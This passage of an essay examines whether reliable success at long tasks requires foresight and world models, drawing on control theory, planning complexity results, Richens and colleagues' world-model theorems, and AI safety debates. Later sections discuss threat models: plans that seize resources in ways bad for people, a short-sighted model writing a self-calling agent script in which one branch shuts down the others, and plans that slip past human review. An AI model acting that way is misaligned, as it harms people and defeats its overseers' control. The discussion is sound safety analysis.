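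Berretty, Goldberg and colleagues proved in *Computing Fence Designs for Orienting Parts* that even the gripper is unnecessary, because a series of fixed fences along a conveyor belt can orient any polygonal part as it slides past.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, the paper in which Touchette and Lloyd first stated their theorem, points out that if blind control reduces a system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and surroundings must rise by at least as much. Blind orienting relies on friction and contact to transfer the disorder in the part's angle to the surroundings. It also relies on knowing the part's shape. Goldberg's algorithm takes a list of the part's corners as input, and a sequence computed for one polygon isn't guaranteed to orient another.

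These examples refute the first premise as a universal claim, but not the second. The gripper has no sensor and the fences don't move, yet whoever designed the sequence had to work out where each action would leave the part from every possible starting angle. The plan contains that information, although the device that carries it out observes nothing.

### Planning without observation and planning with branches

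AI planning researchers study the same choice in general form. In conformant planning, the planner must find a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal without any observations. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) defines a conformant plan as one that works from every possible initial state, which is the same as the shared-plan condition. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) gives the example of a microprocessor at power-up, whose internal state is unknown and cannot be observed. In contingent planning, the plan is a policy with branches for different observations.

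A planner that cannot observe has to keep track of the set of states the world might be in. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ states, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. Five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets.

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, finished classifying how hard it is to decide whether any plan is certain to succeed. In the table, "complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class.

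| What the planner faces | Form of the plan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions | Sequence | PSPACE-complete: solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem |
| Uncertainty, everything observable | Branching | EXP-complete: solvable in exponential time |
| Uncertainty, nothing observable | Sequence | EXPSPACE-complete: solvable with exponential memory |
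| Uncertainty, some things observable | Branching | 2-EXP-complete: solvable in doubly exponential time |

A plan that does without observation is therefore simpler to carry out but harder to find. A conformant plan is a list of steps, like an ordinary plan with a known starting state, but finding one can take exponentially more memory. This fits the conservation idea quite well, because the acting system has less to work out when the planner has already considered all the cases. Problems with partial observation are the hardest, since the planner has to handle both branches and sets of possible states.

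Rintanen's results concern plans that must succeed with certainty. If a planner without observation only has to reach a given probability of success below one, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Limiting plan length makes planning much easier. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) cites the result that finding a conformant plan of polynomially bounded length is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against all possibilities, here whether some plan works in all latent states.

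These are all worst cases, and actual problems can be much easier. Palacios and Geffner showed that many of the standard test problems have a small set of critical initial states, and any plan that works from those states works from all the others too. Their planner used this to turn conformant problems into ordinary ones, and it performed best in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition. But they also remarked that few practical problems are purely conformant, and they valued conformant plans mostly as a component of contingent planning. This suggests that the first premise, though not a theorem about all tasks, is true of most practical planning tasks.

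### When the first premise holds

Under a fixed plan, each latent state leads to some final situation, and the plan is fully robust only if all of those situations satisfy the goal. This can happen in two ways. The environment may merge the latent states, as the gripper does, or the final situations may differ but all satisfy the goal because the plan leaves enough margin. For example, a traveller who stays at the airport the night before will catch her flight even if transport to the airport is cancelled in the morning.

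Overwhelming force is an extreme kind of margin. A commenter on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* discussed nuclear bombs as an example of something that robustly reaches an end state. The bombs do so only because almost nothing can withstand that much energy, and they do the same thing whatever their surroundings. The commenter suggested that a theorem linking success to internal structure might have to require actions specific to the starting situation.

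The first premise therefore holds when the environment does not merge the latent states by itself and no practical margin covers nearly all of them. Most long plans include some steps that require a response to hidden circumstances and some that don't. A builder can pour foundations strong enough for any likely soil, but still has to check what the supplier delivered. A plan must include a response if even one step has neither merging nor a sufficient margin, and the hidden circumstance that step depends on is reasonably likely.

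### Chaotic systems and opponents

In a chaotic system, small differences grow instead of merging. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. At each step, a number x between 0 and 1 becomes r·x·(1 − x). With r at 3.7825, x would stay at a balance point near 0.7356 if it started there exactly, but small errors grow by about 50 per cent per step on average. After twenty steps an error is more than 3,500 times larger, so a fixed plan could reliably finish within 0.01 of its target only if the starting value were known to within about three millionths.

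If every available action increases entropy, ΔH_blind is negative and blind control cannot hold the system in place. Touchette and Lloyd used Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's feedback method, which measures x and slightly adjusts r whenever x is close to the balance point. In their simulation, it held x near that point from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as they switched it off. By Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, a controller must gather at least 0.59 bits per step to hold x steady at this setting. They ran about 10,000 trajectories for each case, and the controlled values never stayed closer to the target than the theorem allows.

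Engineers face the same difficulty on a much larger scale when they try to control turbulence. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applied a related theory to turbulent flow along a wall, where a controller reduces drag by acting at the wall to counter the motion its sensors detect.

Chaos strongly supports the claim that success needs a response, but it supports the claim that success needs foresight much more weakly. The feedback rule only multiplies the latest error by a constant, and doesn't predict where x will be twenty steps later. Somebody had to analyse the map to choose a suitable constant, but after that, frequent observation and correction keep x near its target, which a long forecast could not do.

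Fixed plans do even worse against an opponent, because the latent state may then depend on the plan. Suppose the opponent reads the controller's plan before setting the twenty lamps. Any fixed set of presses then fails every time. Pressing at random still succeeds about once in a million attempts, and a controller that sees the lamps before it acts always succeeds. A plan that works in 999 states out of 1,000 is robust against chance, but an opponent who knows the plan can choose the remaining state every time.

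Planning against an opponent has the structure that Rintanen used in his proofs for branching plans. The planner needs only one good option at each of its own choices, but the plan must include a good continuation for every option the environment could choose.

A fixed plan can still beat an opponent if its margin is large enough, but the opponent has reason to look for ways to remove it. The commenter who discussed nuclear bombs also considered a computer that steers the world through a software exploit, and objected that this would work only until someone patched the exploit.

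## Theorems that infer an internal model from successful behaviour

The second premise of the argument is that a system needs information about what each action leads to in order to behave differently in the right ways. Several theorems bear on this premise. Each starts from a standard of success and derives something that every system meeting the standard must contain, usually called a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators alike, and that one can even regard a policy as containing such a model implicitly. Some of the theorems show only that a system must contain a record of the current situation, which is not enough for the second premise.

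### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, fourteen years after Ashby published the law of requisite variety, he and the engineer Roger Conant published a stronger result. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they wrote that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structures.

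In their setting, a regulator sees the state of a system and picks a response. The state and the response determine the outcome, and the regulator succeeds if it minimizes the outcome's entropy. Suppose in some state it sometimes picks a response leading to outcome x and sometimes one leading to y. It could lower the entropy by always producing, in that state, whichever of the two is already more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

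The theorem therefore shows that the best and simplest regulator has one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby counted this list of responses as a model of the system, but the response can be the same for every state. A controller that always moves the lamp's switch to the marked "off" position is a perfect regulator and as simple as possible, yet it contains no information about the lamp. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has access to the system's full state from the outset.

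Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His repair gives the regulator only partial information about the system and requires it to store what it has learned in a memory before it finds out which of several goals it will have to pursue.

For example, suppose a traveller hears the morning's traffic report and may keep one short note from it before learning where she has to go. If she knew the trip in advance, she could just write "take the coach". But suppose that on one possible trip, the express is worth waiting for only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to run. Her note then has to distinguish a 60 per cent chance from a 90 per cent chance. If the possible trips are varied enough, any two different sets of probabilities call for different choices on at least one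 trip. To choose well on every trip, she needs a note that distinguishes all such sets, so it must contain everything the report implied about the state of the railway.

This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends an intermediate version to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In that intermediate version, the regulator has imperfect knowledge but does not have to prepare for different possible goals. In Wentworth's version, though, the note is about the state of the railway. The traveller also needs to know that the express goes to the airport. That knowledge is part of the rule she uses to turn the note into a choice, and the theorem does not examine that rule.

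### Cancelling a disturbance

In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. It concerns controllers that must completely remove an error despite a persistent disturbance.

Suppose a hill would slow a car by 10 km/h if the engine didn't compensate. A cruise control that pushes hard enough to recover 9 km/h for each 1 km/h of remaining error settles with the car 1 km/h too slow, because 10 − 9 = 1. It can't remove this error, because without an error it would stop pushing. A better controller adds up the error over time and pushes in proportion to the total. The total grows until the car is back at its target speed and then stays constant, which keeps the engine pushing.

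In the general proof, the controller receives no signal once the error is zero, but it must still produce whatever cancels the disturbance. It therefore needs a part that can generate the cancelling signal on its own. For a constant disturbance this part is a running total, and for a regular wave it is an oscillator of the same frequency. A driver who knew the hill could do without such a part by setting the throttle correctly beforehand, but a slightly weaker engine would then leave an error. Francis and Wonham excluded this solution by requiring the error to vanish even if the car differs a little from the designer's estimates.

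The internal model principle is a theorem about robust success, but the model it requires inside the controller is very modest. The running total matches the hill only in that both stay constant. The controller doesn't predict the hill or work out what more throttle will do, and its designer mainly had to know which way to move the throttle to speed the car up. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems that don't use one. On his view, neither result is even evidence that successful agents need models in a more demanding sense.

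### Inferring causes from an adaptable agent

More recent theorems instead concern how much of an agent's environment an observer could reconstruct from the agent's choices alone. If the observer can reconstruct the environment's real probabilities, the agent's policy must contain that information.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, applied this to agents that adapt when the environment changes. An agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Somebody then intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable's value, and the agent has to decide well under the new conditions. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible.

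For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden pump is running, and the pump runs on 70 per cent of days. An experimenter announces that she will switch it off with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. The pump is then running with probability 0.7 × (1 − p), so the best bet changes from "running" to "not running" when p passes 2/7, or about 29 per cent. An observer who sees only the bets can calculate the 70 per cent from the value of p at which the bet changes. If forcing a valve open changes that value, the observer also learns that the valve affects the pump.

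Richens and Everitt proved that an agent's optimal policies under all such interventions, and all random mixtures of them, determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. This model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The result holds for almost all decision tasks. The exceptions are finely tuned tasks, such as one in which a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent's regret is small, the observer can recover an approximate model whose errors are at most proportional to the regret. They also proved a converse, that a good enough causal model can be used to find policies with low regret.

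The theorem allows variables that the agent cannot see, as the conservation argument requires. But it assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, and that its decision does not affect the environment (a bet on the pump, for example, doesn't change the pump). The recovered model therefore describes how other things cause one another, and an agent could have all of it without knowing anything about the distant effects of its own actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a successor, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, that addresses decisions which do affect the environment.

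### Inferring a world model from an agent with many goals

The result most relevant to the second premise is about actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an environment with a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy is deterministic.

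The agent receives goals such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger". The depth of a goal is the number of steps the agent must achieve in order, so this one has depth three. A goal may also offer alternatives, any of which is enough. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time on a goal that the best agent achieves 80 per cent of the time.

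Write P_ss′(a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and P̂_ss′(a) for the observer's estimate of it. The theorem is that, for n greater than 1, the observer can compute estimates from the policy alone that satisfy:

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[ 2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The table gives the largest possible error for an action that works half the time. If that error is 0.5 or more, the estimate could be anything from 0 to 1.

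| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

Competence therefore implies a lot about the agent's information when the goals are deep, but almost nothing when they are shallow. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must contain accurate probabilities if it maintains that performance over long enough sequences.

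The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate 70 per cent of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then get at most k openings in ten pulls, or to press a blue button and then get more than k. When k is 6, the blue option succeeds with probability 0.65 and the red one with 0.35. When k is 7, the probabilities are 0.38 for blue and 0.62 for red. The best agent therefore switches from blue to red at k = 7, and the observer infers that the lever works about seven times in ten. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is less precise. Ten pulls correspond to a goal of depth 21, and more pulls give a finer estimate.

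Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with the least experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 with the most experience and goals of depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee about them. But each agent already planned with an explicit model that it had learned from its experience. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an observer can extract a model from behaviour, but it did not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

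### Competence at immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved a result about myopic agents, which here means agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next step. Even if such an agent is optimal at all of these goals, an observer cannot narrow down any of the transition probabilities from its behaviour.

An optimal choice for an immediate goal depends only on which action is most likely to work. If an optimal agent presses button A rather than button B to light a lamp, then A is at least as likely to light it as B, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the same policy is optimal for every possible value of the probability.

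This supports Wentworth's idea that how much foresight a solution needs depends on the problem, not on how the solver is built. The result shows only that myopic agents don't need a world model to succeed, not that they lack one. It also does little to weaken evhub's proposal, because an imitator that matches HCH's outputs achieves the same deep goals, and its behaviour has to contain the information those goals require.

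### What happens when states are hidden

The theorem about deep goals assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which Richens and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation is serious for the conservation argument because the assumption excludes latent states. In the railway example, the traveller could always see the status of every line. She would still face chance events, such as a train breaking down on the way, but no cancellation would be hidden from her.

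Two papers from 2026 address this gap. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the true state. The failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose its first move by coin toss and reveal nothing. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower. For an action that works half the time, with fifty attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error rises from 0.075 to 0.12.

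Cifuentes explains why the extension is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, so the robot might have to bet on how often a gate will open when it can't see the gate. It could then succeed without knowing that it had. The only thinking needed is the comparison at the start. After the first choice, the robot can move at random, because there is no deadline and random movement will eventually produce the required number of attempts. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations.

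Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent that sees only part of the state has to average over all the states it might be in, and that two environments with different hidden workings can look the same on every goal up to a given depth. Because of these problems, he considers predictions of observations instead of trying to recover the hidden workings. Given a history of observations and actions, the agent must bet on whether some event will be observed after a prescribed sequence of further actions. He requires the agent to do well only on average over such bets, not on every one.

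Nayebi proved that an agent with low average regret must usually be right about the clear cases. Suppose half of the bets concern events whose probability is at least 75 per cent or at most 25, and the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible by 2 per cent on average. Then, in that half, the agent bets on the wrong side with an average probability of at most 6 per cent. An observer cannot tell from bets at even odds how confident the agent is, because a 60 per cent event and a 90 per cent event call for the same bet. To recover the actual probabilities, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between the event and lotteries with various known odds.

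A second theorem of his concerns memory. Turner's driver finds road A closed and returns to the fork, where he sees the same view as when he started. "Road A leads to the shop" was a good bet before the trip, but now it is a bad one. Any agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two situations must lose in at least one of them. To succeed when some states are hidden, an agent must therefore remember whatever parts of its history change which bet is right.

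Of these results, Nayebi's is the closest to the conservation claim, because the prescribed sequences can be long and the predicted events far away. But its tasks are already predictions, and an agent that reliably wins bets about the distant effects of actions obviously has information about those effects. Nayebi's contribution is to measure how much. He stresses that the tasks determine what the agent must represent, and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. It is harder to establish whether an agent that has to *bring about* a distant result, without ever betting on one, needs the same information.

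### From a recoverable model to a forecast

The model that Richens and colleagues recover gives only the probability of each next state after each action, so predicting what happens after a hundred steps requires combining these probabilities. Small errors in them can then change the prediction a great deal. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, all hundred succeed 37 per cent of the time, but an estimate of 0.98 per step gives only 13 per cent. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent ever combines the probabilities in this way.

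The theorem's guarantee is particularly weak for rare events. If a machine fails once in 1,000 operations, then for an agent with goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. Such an agent could meet the theorem's standard while behaving as if the machine never failed. But a plan that uses the machine 1,000 times will more likely than not involve at least one failure, so robust success on that plan would require information that the general standard does not guarantee.

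The theorems also require competence at many different goals, whereas the conservation argument can apply to a system with only one. Goldberg's gripper reliably orients its part, but nobody could work out from its sequence of movements how the part would respond to other movements. A long project may supply some of the missing variety, because each hidden problem gives the system a new subgoal, such as replacing a supplier or repairing a tool. A system able to finish many kinds of long project therefore plausibly contains a broad model, but this is an extra assumption that none of the theorems proves.

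Finally, an observer may be able to recover a model that the agent doesn't use. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. The robot with the lever could follow a card that reads "blue for k up to 6, red from 7". An observer could infer from the card that the lever works about 70 per cent of the time, but the robot only has to look up a number.

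Such a list soon grows too long, as the traveller's card did. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. With just two states and two actions, there are at least 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ goals of depth ten, a number with more than 300 billion digits. An agent that handled all of them would have to work out its answers from something much smaller, and a world model is the obvious candidate. But the proof by Richens and colleagues uses far fewer goals. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, with fifty attempts per goal, an agent could handle them with a list of roughly 100,000 first moves and a table of routes between states. A computer could easily store both, and an observer could extract an accurate world model from them. As with Goldberg's gripper, the second premise would be true, but any reasoning would have happened beforehand.

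## Thought experiments about where the reasoning takes place

When a robot follows a card of prepared answers, any reasoning behind the answers took place before the robot moved. According to the third premise, producing such answers requires someone or something to reason about distant consequences. According to the fourth, the AI did that reasoning. We can test both premises by imagining a successful system that doesn't reason as it acts and asking who or what did the reasoning instead.

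### A rule that leads out of a maze

A person lost in a hedge maze can often get out by walking with one hand on the hedge. This wall-following rule works in every simply connected maze, meaning one whose inner walls all connect to the outer wall. The walls then form one continuous surface, so a walker who never lifts her hand eventually reaches the exit.

Suppose a maze is a ten-by-ten grid of cells, with exactly one route between any two cells. There are more than 10⁴² such mazes. Each has 99 openings between neighbouring cells, and the walker goes through each opening at most once in each direction, so she always gets out within about 200 steps. She takes different turns in different mazes, as the first premise requires, but she responds only to the wall beside her and never represents the exit or knows which way it lies.

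The fourth premise is therefore false for this task. The person who worked out the rule did the reasoning, using a short argument about continuous walls that covers all 10⁴² mazes. Having a huge number of latent states does not by itself make a task require extensive foresight, because one general fact may determine what to do in all of them.

Given enough time, a walker who picks a direction at random in each cell will also get out, and this method doesn't need an inventor who has worked out anything about mazes. If the 100 cells form a single winding corridor and she starts at the closed end, she takes 9,801 steps on average to reach the last cell, while a wall-follower takes 99.

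Like the driver who tried roads until he saw the shop, both walkers rely on their mistakes doing nothing worse than wasting time. The wall-follower also needs the right kind of maze, because if she starts with her hand on a block of hedge that is separate from the rest, she will circle it forever.

### Writing out every branch in advance

A lookup table is a list that pairs every possible input with an output. In an example from Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT*, a program that needs the product of two numbers between 1 and 100 can either multiply them or look up the answer in a table of 10,000 entries. The traveller's card is a small lookup table.

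If a plan may meet 50 hidden problems, each either present or absent, the full table needs a branch for every combination, which makes 2⁵⁰ branches, or about 10¹⁵. An author who wrote one branch per second would need about 36 million years to finish. With 300 hidden problems, the branches would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains that a program containing a table with enough entries is longer than one that computes the answers. Efficient encoding makes the table smaller, but the table still grows with the number of entries.

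These numbers can mislead, because many plans don't need a separate entry for each branch. If each hidden problem has a remedy that works regardless of the other problems, then 50 lines such as "if the express is off, take the coach" cover all 10¹⁵ cases. If the problems interact in pairs, there are 1,225 pairs with four combinations each, so 4,900 lines are enough, and people do write manuals that long. The table becomes impossible to write only if the right response depends on many of the problems at once and no general rule, like the one for mazes, captures the pattern.

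A table also does not necessarily take the reasoning out of the AI, because the AI may have done the reasoning earlier, when it wrote the table. The fourth premise fails only if someone or something else supplied the answers.

### Where a working table comes from

*GAZP vs. GLUT* discusses a lookup table as part of a debate about consciousness and "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If a philosopher proposes that a zombie's skull contains a table of all the inputs and outputs of some human's brain, Yudkowsky asks how anything so improbable came to exist. *Seq Rerun GAZP vs. GLUT*, which dates the essay to April 2008, calls this the game of "follow-the-improbability".

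The same question applies to plans. Suppose the traveller's card has eight branches, each with two options, one of them right. Someone who fills it in by tossing a coin has a 1 in 256 chance of getting the whole card right. For a table with 2⁵⁰ branches, the chance is one in a number with more than 300 trillion digits. If such a table works, luck is not a plausible explanation, and it makes sense to look for the process that filled it in.

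Printing all 256 possible cards does not get around this. One of them is certain to be right, and nobody has to think about trains to print them. But to pick the right one, the traveller needs the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, as many as she would need to fill in a blank card.

This supports the second premise more than the third. It shows that the information about consequences came from somewhere, but not that anybody made a forecast. The traveller might have found the right card by trial and error over many years, and the driver's family could have found their route the same way.

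### The four outputs of an oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Developers might ask an oracle for a plan and carry it out themselves, hoping to keep the dangerous kind of reasoning out of the system that acts. Nate Soares argued against this hope in the comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* where he described reasoners as compressed plans.

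His argument rests on time as well as on the size of the decision tree. When an experiment gives a surprising result, scientists may have to rethink the concepts they use to describe the subject. Somebody who writes the whole plan in advance must do that rethinking for every result that might occur, whereas a reasoner on the spot does it only for the result that does occur. Soares concluded that, for a task in a large and chaotic world, an oracle has four possible outputs:

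1. It finds no plan.
2. It runs out of memory and time.
3. It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner while events unfold.
4. It asks for observations as they come in and returns one action at a time, which people by default cannot interpret.

The first two are useless. With the third, developers must ensure that the reasoner in the plan is safe, and with the fourth, the oracle is itself the live reasoner. Soares also doubted that a plan of the third kind would specify a tidy mind with clearly stated objectives. Such a mind is hard to design, and he expected the first sufficiently capable reasoner to be a system that had slowly learned to think through practice, with goals that nobody could easily identify.

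The list leaves out short plans that work, such as the wall-following rule or Goldberg's sequence for orienting parts. Soares allowed for some of these. He thought enormous amounts of fast trial and error might produce a cure for cancer without a live reasoner in the plan, and claimed only that he knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy. His argument therefore applies to tasks that have no short plan, and anyone who applies it to a given task still has to show that the task has none.

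If an oracle could output a finished design for Yudkowsky's nanosystem that engineers build and that then works unattended, even that system might not need a reasoner running during the "hours and days" that follow. But the oracle would have to work out beforehand how the machine would behave over that time, so the AI would still need foresight and the fourth premise would still hold.

### A book that could beat Magnus Carlsen

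Soares used chess as an example of a domain too chaotic for a complete plan. An oracle cannot list the right move for every possible game, so it has to see each new position. Richard Korzekwa, a commenter, wondered whether this was true of narrower tasks. He thought a readable set of instructions might give him better than even odds of beating one particular expert once, by exploiting unnoticed habits in that expert's play. The discussion turned to whether a book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

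Such a book could teach the beginner to play better. Rafael Harth pointed out that players already use concepts such as "pressure" to summarize many positions, and that an ideal book might introduce a hundred more. Martin Randall was confident that Carlsen would crush a beginner who had read a chess book written by God. Carlsen would still search more deeply, remember more openings and blunder less. Readers also often play worse just after finishing a chess book, until they have practised using its advice.

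The book could instead list the moves to play. Harth said that God could predict Carlsen's replies and fit the winning moves on half a page. Randall doubted that any ordinary superintelligence could do this, since Carlsen's play would depend on his mood and his earlier games. At best, the superintelligence could look for lines in which Carlsen's replies were nearly forced.

Randall estimated how often this would work. He assumed that the beginner could recall 1,000 moves perfectly, and that Carlsen would suspect nothing and would resign a lost position. He then followed a well-known opening through a database of games. On the first six moves, Black played the expected reply 73, 72, 83, 100, 55 and 85 per cent of the time, which multiply to about 20 per cent. He estimated that a typical game needs about 30 moves. If Black's later replies were as predictable as the first six, the game would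 follow the line to the end about once in 3,000 attempts. Even if each reply were 98 per cent predictable, Black would follow a 40-move line only 45 per cent of the time.

The line would also have to win. Randall thought this would require every grandmaster and chess program to have missed forced wins from familiar positions. If Carlsen did suspect something, he could leave the book at once by playing an unusual reply.

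Harth became convinced that memorised forcing lines would not work, but he still didn't know how much a perfect book could teach. Randall moved closer to Harth's view on that question after another commenter mentioned research on "machine teaching", in which a teacher chooses the examples that a learner sees. Korzekwa noted that a full simulation of Carlsen would be enough to write the list of moves but would involve a reasoner. Soares accepted that people could probably compress chess plans to some extent without including a full reasoner. He still wanted to know what kind of thinking had gone into the compression and what kind the plan itself would involve.

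Both kinds of book fit the conservation claim. Whoever writes a list of winning moves has already looked ahead for the beginner, while a reader who has learned good principles looks ahead during the game. The book of principles does more to weaken the fourth premise, because an AI could write it without foreseeing any particular game.

### What "most plans" means

The dialogue that Soares was commenting on gives a more general reason to expect any plan for a hard task to involve a reasoner. A lightly fictionalised John Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He claims that most of the plans that might work involve consequentialism and acquiring resources, because consequentialism is an effective way of reaching goals and takes few bits to specify. Since human values take many bits to specify, most of these plans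 acquire resources in ways that are bad for people.

Wentworth's list contains only plans, with no agent choosing among them. He wanted to show that the difficulty comes from searching for a good plan, whatever kind of AI does it. He thinks nearly all possible plans fail and most of those that work are harmful, although someone who asks an oracle for 100 plans may expect about half to be reasonable.

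A commenter objected that for every plan to build a reasoner and delegate the problem to it, there is another plan that directly carries out whatever the reasoner would have done. This second plan may be extremely complicated, so the claim should be that most *simple* plans that are likely to work involve consequentialism. The commenter suggested that hard problems may be exactly the ones for which avoiding the reasoner makes the plan much more complicated.

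The counterpart is likely to work only if it includes what the reasoner would have done in every latent state. The actions the reasoner actually takes would make a short list with no reasoner in it, but nobody can identify that list in advance, just as nobody can choose the right presses for the lamps without seeing them.

A reply pointed out that "most" is also unclear without a measure, a rule for how much each plan counts. If the list includes only plans up to some maximum length, it may leave out the enormous counterparts. If the list is infinite, nobody can count the plans, and any measure that makes "most" meaningful will favour simple ones. One common measure gives a plan of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so making a plan 100 bits longer divides its weight by about 10³⁰. If every plan up to some maximum length counts equally instead, about half the total weight goes to plans of exactly that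 length, and simplicity hardly matters.

The measure also depends on the form of the plan. Another commenter compared two ways of asking for a cancer cure. If the answer must be a chemical mixture for injection, it could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, but that mixture is far more complicated than a drug that kills the tumour. If the answer is a program to run on a server, it has to gain influence over the physical world before it can treat anyone. Engineers can therefore make plans that contain a reasoner less likely by restricting the kind of answer they accept, as Hobson did with his boxes of 100 atoms. The commenter accepted that this works only for some tasks, and that there would be commercial pressure to build systems with broader access to the world.

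Wentworth's argument is therefore persuasive for a search that favours short plans and accepts answers of any kind, but it does not show that every workable plan contains a reasoner.

### When a short-sighted model writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by Veedrac, illustrates how easily a system could propose delegation. In the story, a developer has a text-prediction model with no goals and no memory between calls. Each call gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a script of a few lines. The script would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run the code.

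The developer doesn't run the script, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if it had run. The script might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. Or some of the calls might have produced code that kept track of the remaining time, recovered from errors and stored results in a shared database. In the most dramatic version, one branch shuts down the others and coordinates the whole effort. The result is an agent that works towards getting paperclips over many steps, although each call still involves only ten seconds of thought.

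The model needed little foresight to write the script. It only had to recognise that such a program was likely to be effective, and Veedrac describes this recognition as containing some elements of consequentialism. The long-range planning would take place later, in the model, the script and the stored results together, as in TekhneMakre's assemblage of myopic reasoners. The fourth premise could be false of the model alone but true of the model with its script, so anyone who applies the premise has to say which system they mean.

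A story cannot show that many ten-second calls would produce competent planning. But programs that call a language model repeatedly and act on its answers have since become common, so the script itself is no longer far-fetched. Veedrac concluded that the danger comes from very good answers to general problems, and that agents are only the most accessible way to put them into effect. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the most effective answer may be a script that calls some other model.

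### A minimum for every goal

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, suggested that each goal requires some minimum amount of consequentialism. He compared it to buying an apple that costs a dollar. Any plan that collects less than a dollar fails. If collecting even one dollar is too dangerous, then weakening a system that could collect a hundred dollars until it collects only one does not make it safe. Gao therefore thought researchers should compare the minimum consequentialism that a pivotal act requires with the maximum that is safe. He warned, when publishing the idea, that he was still confused and not confident in his conclusions.

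Gao defined consequentialism as the ability to reach a goal from a broader set of initial states. This makes his minimum nearly a truism, because reliably reaching a goal from many starting points requires the ability to do so. The minimum can also be met without forecasting. The wall-follower reaches the exit from any cell in more than 10⁴² mazes, so she is highly consequentialist by his definition, but she never predicts where a turning will lead.

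Gao then extended the idea to tools. People use tools to achieve goals, so he treated the person and the tool as a single agent subject to the same minimum. This is a useful way to state the conservation claim because it covers the whole process, not just the AI. But a minimum for the pair does not determine how much each contributes. In Hobson's scheme, the engineers do nearly all the long-range reasoning.

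Gao expected human control to add only a little safety. A person can reject plans that look dangerous, but she may miss the faults in a plan that looks fine. If most plans that look acceptable are bad, a tool that searches for plans she will accept is likely to find a bad one. Gao thought it highly likely that most such plans are bad, though he also noted that disguising a harmful plan might take a lot of optimisation.

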